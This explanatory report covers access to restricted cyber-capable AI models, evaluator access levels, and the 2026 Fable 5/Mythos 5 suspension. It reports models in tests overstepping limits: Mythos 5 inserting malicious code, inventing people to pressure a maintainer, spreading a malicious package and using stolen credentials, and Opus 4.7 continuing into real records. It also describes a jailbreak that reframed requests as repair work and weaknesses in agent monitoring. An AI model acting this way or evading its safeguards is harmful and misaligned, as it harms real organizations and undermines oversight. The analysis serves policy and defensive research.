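Under the usual disclosure convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, but if a vendor misses it, users have less time before the details are public.

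Whether it is safer to leave the flaws alone depends on whether somebody else would have found them. Finding a flaw and publishing a patch creates a new danger if nobody else would have found it. But if criminals would have found the flaw within months using an open-weight model, fixing it first removes a danger that would have arisen anyway.

There is some evidence that different defenders find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and 1,670 in early November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the real rise was probably more gradual. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck noted that AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Attackers can probably also find flaws that several defenders have found independently.

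Rediscovery also reduces the credit any one organization deserves. If AISLE would have fixed the OpenSSL flaw anyway, Anthropic's discovery of it prevented nothing. The benefit of admitting an organization, like the harm, needs to be compared with what would have happened if it had not been admitted, and figures like 129,000 don't include that comparison.

VulnCheck also tracked 442 publicly registered flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers. If so, the unfixed flaws are less dangerous than you would expect from their number, but fixing them also prevents less harm. Alternatively, the patches may have arrived in time. Either way, there is no sign so far that the program's discoveries have caused a wave of attacks.

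### The case for defenders first

Anthropic argues for Glasswing because it expects attackers to get a comparable model whatever it does. In June it warned that other AI companies might soon release one without safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. If attackers and defenders got such a model on the same day, attackers would do better at first, because an exploit is useful within hours and a fix takes months to reach most users. Giving defenders access earlier lets them fix some vulnerabilities before attackers get a comparable model.

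Two weeks to write a patch plus a median of 87 days to install it is just over three months, not counting the wait for someone to check the report. AISI put the open-weight lag at four to seven months. So if a partner finds a flaw in its first month of access, a typical user might be protected before an open model catches up, but most users probably won't be if the partner finds it in the fifth month. This makes early admission considerably more valuable than late admission. It also means that the five weeks between the White House's objection and the June expansion had a downside, because the companies kept waiting had flaws in their software throughout.

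The argument for admitting an organization is strongest when many others use its software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, organizations outside Glasswing, such as a dentist's office, get the update too. Most of the first partners and many of the June entrants make widely used software.

The dentist's office is still worse off than Microsoft. It has to wait for other people's patches and then install them, while attackers learn from every patch where to look. It may also run old equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports, or custom software that no Glasswing member will ever scan. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP wrote in a joint report that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, according to CyberScoop.

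Foreign defenders also objected that all eleven outside launch partners were based in the United States. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* argues that countries outside the program will see it as a threat to their independence and turn to open-weight models, such as the one the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late April. Its evidence about what those countries want consists largely of online comments. But an excluded defender will use the best tool it can get, and AISLE's experiments with cheap models suggested that this tool may be fairly good at finding flaws. Exclusion probably hurts a defender more when it needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is urgent, since the open models were much weaker at producing exploits.

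The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, which answers part of this complaint. Anthropic also helps some outsiders without giving them the model. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that gives open-source projects free, regular scans by the company's strongest models. A project that receives only reports has no account for a criminal to steal, which avoids much of the risk in the leak calculation. But someone could still steal the reports, and someone has to act on them. A small hospital could get similar help from a security firm with permission to use the model for clients, if it can afford one.

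The defenders-first argument would be weak if the lead were very short, because few fixes would reach users in time. It would also be weak if the lead were very long, because members could be waiting for an attack that wasn't coming while criminals had years to steal access.

### When one more organization lowers the risk

Admitting an organization lowers the total risk if

harm prevented by its fixes > harm from a possible leak + harm from flaws it finds but nobody fixes

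Admitting another organization lowers the total risk if the protection it adds outweighs the risk it adds. Its fixes count as added protection only if nobody else would have made them in time, and only for users who install them. If computing power is short, the protection lost when other members' scans slow down counts against admitting it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a software vendor would find 20 such flaws, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leading to an attack that costs $10 million. Fixing one flaw then prevents $10,000 of expected harm. If the vendor fixes all 20, it prevents $200,000, which is more than the $150,000 its possible leak adds, so the total risk falls. If it fixes only 12 percent of them, the share in Anthropic's open-source figures, it prevents $24,000 and the total risk rises, even without counting the danger from the 17 or 18 flaws left open.

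A vendor that can repair its own product and send updates to millions of users passes this test easily. A tenth security firm that wants to scan the same popular open-source libraries may well fail unless it also writes the patches, because it would mostly send duplicate reports to maintainers who already can't keep up. The water company is harder to judge. It probably can't patch the control software it buys, but if the model shows that an outsider could reach a pump from the internet, the company can disconnect the pump the same day.

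Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patches. In October, when its partners already had at least 100,000 verified findings, it wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". As long as maintainers remain the bottleneck, paying more of them could reduce the risk further than admitting another organization would, without creating another way for a model to leak.

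The two sides of the inequality also last for different lengths of time. A leak adds risk only while the model keeps its capability lead, but a fix protects people for as long as they use the software. A new leak of Mythos Preview would now add little risk, while the fixes its first partners made are still in place.

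## Do auditors and safety researchers add a different kind of risk?

External evaluators test a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, ideally before release, when the developer can still change its plans. The reason to admit them is therefore different from the reason to admit a bank or a water company, which would use the model to patch its software.

Few outside groups test unreleased models. An entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine, including AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and METR (a nonprofit that studies what models can do on their own). Few people see any one model. In a February description of its security measures, METR (2026) says that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can read its answers.

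But those people may need more access than a commercial partner gets. If a tester asks how to make a virus spread more easily and the model refuses, the refusal doesn't show whether the model can answer, and a criminal might get the answer with a jailbreak. Testers therefore ask for the helpful-only version, which lacks the trained refusals that Mythos keeps even for Anthropic's partners. They may also want to fine-tune the model, see its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and learn how its safeguards work.

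### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluator access into three levels. Each level sets what kind of access evaluators get to the model and how much information they get about it, and all three give them at least 20 business days.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator can send requests and read answers but can't see inside the model. This level includes the helpful-only version, the model's raw reasoning, snapshots from different stages of training, and the option to turn off the filters. The evaluator can distinguish a refusal from real inability and find the more obvious weaknesses. But nobody can try every prompt, so this kind of testing can miss a lot. Charnock and colleagues give an example of misuse in which a malicious evaluator gets the helpful-only version to assist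 with a cyberattack. Successful prompts and the answers they produced could also leak.

Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and the safety classifiers' responses to individual prompts. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't. With the probabilities, evaluators can measure more precisely in fewer attempts, but they can also work out parts of the model's design. If training examples that remove the model's refusals leaked, they would help anyone else who could fine-tune the model.

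At Access Level 3, the evaluator can read and change the model's internal activity and examine the classifiers separately from the model. The developer also shares its full internal test reports, the thresholds at which its filters act, and the prompts it has collected for attacking its own safeguards. This level gives the evaluator the best chance of catching a model that hides an ability during tests, but it also exposes the most information. A skilled evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, and a thief who got the shared files would have a guide to beating its safeguards. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this level of access on a closed model.

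These levels track the exposure of trade secrets more closely than the risk of misuse. Someone planning to attack a hospital's computers needs a model that answers, which Level 1 already provides, and seeing its activations would hardly help. Unless the attacker can steal or reconstruct the weights, the higher levels mainly reveal how the model and its safeguards work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also warns that apparently low-risk access can enable more serious attacks. The report, written for the British defense think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on discussions with 39 experts.

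### Stolen access and stolen knowledge

A thief who steals an evaluator's account can use the model until the developer closes the account, but if they steal a jailbreak that works on the public version, they don't need the account and can pass the jailbreak to anyone with an ordinary subscription. That theft makes the public version less safe, even though nobody outside has used the restricted one.

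If the chance of an attack is proportional to how long a group has help, a stolen jailbreak that helped 13 criminal groups for two weeks would do about as much harm as a stolen account that gave one group the same help for six months.

Developers can often fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and an honest evaluator will have reported it, so a jailbreak that leaks long after the test may do no damage. But knowledge of how the classifiers work could stay useful to attackers for longer, because redesigning classifiers is harder than blocking one prompt. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a detailed description of Fable's classifiers would describe most of what keeps the public from using Mythos.

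Withholding these details also hinders honest testers, who need them too. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI lists of known weaknesses and several versions of their classifiers so that the institutes could look for new weaknesses more effectively.

Evaluators who work with several developers may also carry know-how from one to another, perhaps without meaning to. This could help a company with weaker safeguards catch up sooner, though it isn't misuse.

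### The danger of seeing too little

If an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model to millions of people with safeguards that are too weak, which could easily do more harm than a leak. In the earlier invented example, six months of access for one organization added $150,000 of expected harm. An evaluator with the same monthly chance of a leak, but only 20 business days of access, would add about $23,000, or $46,000 if the lack of refusals doubled the uplift. If releasing the model with an unnoticed capability would do $1 billion of expected damage, an evaluation that made this mistake just 0.005 percentage points less likely would be worth the risk.

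The test is beneficial only if the developer acts on what the evaluator finds, and the calculation leaves out the risk of weaknesses leaking. But the benefit in this example is so much larger than the risk that the test would be worthwhile even if the evaluator were many times more likely to leak.

In practice, evaluators have often had only days for testing. The table uses dates miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, along with METR's *Updates* and *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

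| What they tested | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2 to 3 days of attempted attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| The best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | METR | An assessment period of four weeks, with access to raw reasoning |
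| Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, published March 2026 | One METR employee | Three weeks |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents, published October 2026 | One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group | Three weeks |

According to the Future of Life Institute's entry, the longest continuous access before a release lasted between two and three weeks. In that time, evaluators can run their existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

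Auditors and safety researchers may also get a different version from the one customers or partners receive, as AISI did at first with Mythos Preview. If AISI had tested only the early version, it would have missed the model's ability to take over a simulated industrial network.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that waiting to test the final version is also too late for some dangers, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, came from models at an earlier stage of development. Apollo wants "embedded" evaluators who have the same access as employees. It hopes to be one, so it has an interest in the answer, but GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar recommendation and calls for continuous assessments.

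The clearest discoveries so far concern developers' internal defenses. METR reported that its employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of agents, and that the later exercise at OpenAI revealed others. The companies' own staff had apparently not found these weaknesses.

There is less public evidence of evaluators finding a dangerous capability the developer had missed. METR's tests of Mythos 5, for instance, supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model was still well below the company's own engineers at AI research. Such agreement gives outsiders some reason to trust the developer, but when testing lasts only a few days, the two sides might also agree because both missed the same thing.

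### Has any evaluator misused a model?

No evaluation organization is publicly known to have deliberately misused a model it received for testing. The nearest case is from April, when a contractor for an evaluation company belonged to the group that used Mythos Preview without permission. The lack of other cases is only moderately reassuring. Hurel and colleagues point out that some of the threats they describe are still hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

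Outsiders have tried to get access to AI models through evaluators. METR (2026) described two such attempts in August. In one, a researcher put a METR key for public models on a personal server in March, behind a login page that didn't work. An attacker found the server, asked an AI agent running there for the key, and got it. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because it often uses a great deal of computing power itself, and because the developer had provided the credits free, without a spending limit.

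Evaluators' job is to send the dangerous requests that a developer monitors for, so a thief using an evaluator's account might not stand out.

In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, tried to break into METR. They sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to look for vulnerabilities. Around the same time, METR accidentally left unpublished data exposed, including some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the mistake, and METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited it.

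The most serious documented incidents were accidents during tests. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but its security team didn't notice the behavior until about three days after it began.

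Tests that used an environment from Irregular went worse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told its models they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An older model, Opus 4.7, reached a database of real customer or business records at another organization and kept going after it recognized that the system was real.

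Nobody at AISI or Irregular was trying to hurt anyone, so these cases were mistakes rather than misuse by an evaluator. They show the risk of testing powerful models without the public version's safeguards, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents. Outside access accounts for only part of that risk, because a developer can make the same mistake in its own tests.

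The response also temporarily reduced testing. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and later resumed them with stricter requirements, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had resumed most of its work by October 1, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

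### Safeguards and what they cost

The usual proposal is to let evaluators use the model through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface can let evaluators fine-tune the model or read some of its activations without getting a copy. This makes the weights much harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a dishonest evaluator from asking the model for an exploit. Some researchers propose secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which each side can keep its secrets from the other. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves require everyone to be online at once.

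Evaluators can also work in the developer's offices. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people involved used Anthropic's workspace and equipment. A developer that controls the laptops can notice data leaving them, so it can risk showing the evaluators more. But the evaluators then depend on the company they are judging for tools and desks. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

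Accounts that close automatically at the end of a test would prevent someone from using an old login months later, but they would also make it harder to repeat the test if somebody questions the result. A short-lived key also isn't enough if the thief controls the computer it is on. METR's attacker had arranged to keep access to the researcher's server and could have taken a replacement key from it too.

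Limiting each person's access to what they need seems to have worked better in that case. The researcher whose server leaked had no access to unreleased models, so the thief didn't get any. METR also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. These precautions take staff time at both the developer and the evaluator, and longer tests can delay a release.

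Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but they can leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this because METR had kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

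That is a legitimate concern, since faster rivals could shorten the capability lead. Readers then have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic, but METR has less reason to want a favorable answer, and it saw material that outsiders could not. For an earlier review, METR received five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026).

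### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues think the code makes Level 1 access the minimum, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If they are right, the three working days that AISI had with Opus 4.6 would not have been enough by themselves.

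American state laws put more emphasis on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework without using a helpful-only model, so requiring audits doesn't necessarily give outsiders the access they need to test capabilities.

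Much of the access in the United States therefore rests on voluntary agreements. According to PixelMind AI (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their strongest models before release, which includes testing versions with fewer safeguards and testing in classified settings.

Voluntary access can also disappear quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. The US government had asked developers not to share models with AISI before release but had reversed that request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

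## How was the marginal-risk argument used in the 2026 dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, three days after their launch. This was a far more forceful intervention than asking developers not to share models with a British testing institute. Anthropic's main defense was the marginal-risk argument that Fable added nothing, because people could already use other public models to do what the government was worried about.

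### From launch to suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9, 2026. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which invited developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Participation was voluntary, and one clause ruled out reading the order as authority for a mandatory license.

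Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. That Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and it made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including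 its vetted partners.

Lutnick relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a worldwide license requirement based on this rule as unprecedented. The Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

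### What the jailbreak did

Anthropic had privately shown the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as routine repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

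Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work, since a programmer who repairs a flaw needs to test whether the repair works. But a script that tests a patch may also show how to attack an unpatched system. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

### The two sides

White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. He wrote that the government had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, and that Amodei had dismissed it as not serious and refused to fix it. Albergotti reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

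The government had some reason to worry. Only the classifiers separated Fable from Mythos, and if one team of researchers could get past them within days, a more determined team might get further.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak, so the finding gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". Anthropic added that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to come from a law with a clear and transparent process.

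By the evening of June 14, more than 40 security specialists, including Moussouris, had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led the effort. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, the signatories argued that people could get the same results from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. They also thought the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

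It is unclear whether Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that he resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so at least that evening, the only way to comply with "fix it or withdraw it" was to withdraw Fable.

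Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, so some critics suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. Sacks denied any connection. The administration's motives don't affect whether the jailbreak added risk, though they might explain why officials acted before comparing Fable with other models.

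### How good was Anthropic's reply?

Anthropic published its comparison tests on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. Anthropic tried eight models on the one flaw that Fable had shown how to exploit, and all eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

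If a criminal can do the same thing with Kimi K2.7, the uplift is zero, so it doesn't matter how many people learn the jailbreak. For the tasks in the Amazon paper, this is a good argument.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important of the eight models because it is the only open-weight one. Five of the others are Anthropic's own, and a comparison with those alone would be weaker because a company could justify each release by pointing to its previous ones. The two OpenAI models are somewhat better evidence, although the government could in principle have restricted them too.

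The tests show much less about what else the jailbreak could do. The Amazon researchers used known and planted flaws, which can show whether Fable refuses a request but not the limit of what it can do once it complies. Finding that limit would require using the same technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Kimi K2.7 can't. Anthropic said the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the tests it described used only the flaws from the Amazon report.

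Stamos offered some evidence that the technique could not be extended much further. He told Axios that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all the security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. In his view, only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. Anthropic also reported that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This suggests that a broad bypass was hard to find, but it doesn't reduce the harm one would do. A complete bypass of the cyber classifiers would give the public roughly what Glasswing partners have, and Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

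The comparison with Kimi K2.7 also has no bearing on Mythos 5, which the order covered too. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners, so they had no need to jailbreak the model. The risk depended on who could get into a partner's account and whether the partners themselves were suitable. Officials reportedly suspected, but did not tell Anthropic, that a China-linked group had gained access. Later in June, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported a worry that Anthropic had admitted partners too closely tied to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

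Moussouris also argued that nobcould meaningfully fix the behavior without making Fable worse at defense. She was about half right. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. If the technique really added no uplift, the new classifier caused this inconvenience without preventing any harm, unless it also stops some more serious jailbreak that nobody has reported.

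### Why did the vetted partners get access back first?

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. More than 100 US companies and government agencies could use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time.

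The government restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5, even though the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5. This order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who would be using each version, because if they had cared only about what each version could do, they would have restored Fable 5 first.

The earlier invented numbers show how this could be reasonable. At $150,000 of added expected harm per organization, 100 organizations add $15 million. Suppose ten criminal groups use a jailbreak of the public version to attempt the same $500 million attack. The jailbreak would also add $15 million of expected harm if it raised each group's chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points.

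But this justifies holding Fable back only if a jailbreak gives some uplift. If officials had fully accepted Anthropic's argument that the known jailbreak gave none, and had not worried about other jailbreaks, they would have had little reason to keep Fable off the market longer than Mythos. So the sequence suggests that on June 26 they still doubted Fable's safeguards or wanted protection against undiscovered jailbreaks.

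Other explanations are possible. The approved organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure, so keeping Mythos from them had significant drawbacks. A list of 100 names may also be quicker to approve than a new classifier. Bove noted that the staged return matched Anthropic's own order of release. The two sides seem to have agreed more about that order than their public statements suggested.

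The June 12 order had barred every foreigner from using Mythos 5, but the new exemption also covered foreign employees of the approved organizations and of Anthropic. Officials apparently decided that an employer's controls were a better guide to risk than an employee's nationality.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic says government researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the original order is harder to justify, because the old safeguards had prompted it.

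Some vetted partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than the public did for Fable 5. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners. A foreign Glasswing member could use Fable 5 on July 1, like anyone else, but still needed the US government's agreement to use Mythos 5.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It then published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

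| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
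| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

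That rule makes Anthropic's June argument part of the scale. Based on Anthropic's comparison tests, the jailbreak Amazon reported would score 0, however easy it was to use. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that outcome, though Amazon is helping to draft the scale.

The rule is sensible when a jailbreak adds no capability, but a score of zero may reflect the targets the researchers chose. If a team tries a new technique only on easy flaws, it will find no capability gain, and the scoring will stop before anyone considers how broadly the technique works. Reviewers could reduce this problem by trying each new technique on a few hard targets before giving it a zero.

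Anthropic illustrates how scores change over time with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have produced a large capability gain. One that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This correctly measures added risk, but as public models improve, jailbreaks that unlock increasingly dangerous abilities can keep getting the same low score.

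Anthropic uses similar reasoning in Fable's filters. They are meant to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", or finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Finding easier flaws counts as low risk, although in July the filters still blocked much of it as a precaution. Such a filter has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, possibly before anyone has found it, and Anthropic has to update it whenever a rival releases a better model.

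Anthropic published the scale as a proposal and asked for criticism. It also opened a program through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praised the program for letting researchers publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. But the program pays nothing, and it excludes jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons, for which Anthropic has not proposed a comparable scale.

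### GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced that it would not yet release its new model, GPT-5.6, to the public. Two White House offices had asked the company to stagger the launch. Quartz (2026) reported that access would begin with 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees the government was approving customers one by one.

According to Quartz, the government wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. OpenAI had to wait although nobody had publicly identified a problem with its model, and it did not present the delay as a response to a jailbreak. Anthropic, by contrast, had to defend a model that was already public against a specific finding.

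OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as much output. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below its Critical threshold. Less than three months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, OpenAI was ready to sell, with safeguards, a model that had similar results on one of the main tests.

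The 20 partners got early access to a model with its safeguards still on. The safeguards might block some of their requests, and OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. This kind of access adds less risk than access to Mythos 5, because someone who stole a partner's account would still need a jailbreak to get the most dangerous help.

OpenAI complied but argued that government approval should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others. The Commerce Department approved a public launch after further tests by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. The model went on general sale on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The delay may have been worthwhile if the tests found a weakness that OpenAI then fixed, but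 neither the government nor OpenAI has published such a finding.

### The rules since August

The June 2 executive order had given officials 60 days to design a permanent arrangement. Developers can ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold based on a classified test. If the model does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets access, and then choose the partners together with the government.

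The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing sources briefed on the framework, reports that the models would stay in high-security environments during the 30 days, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. These precautions are sensible, since the government's own access could also lead to leaks. The sources could not say which organizations would qualify as trusted partners, or whether foreign governments could.

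The framework does not cover open-weight models, so a newly published one could raise the public baseline while a vetted bank is still waiting for permission to use a closed model. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which would be the time partners have to fix their software. If a 30-day review delays their access, they could lose between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

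The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The NSA has relevant expertise, but it also uses Mythos, reportedly for attacks on foreign networks. It may therefore benefit when few others have the same model, which gives it a reason to favor narrow access whatever the risk of misuse.

Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary "in name only", because developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, but warned that under secret rules a president could admit one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and exclude the other's. He wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

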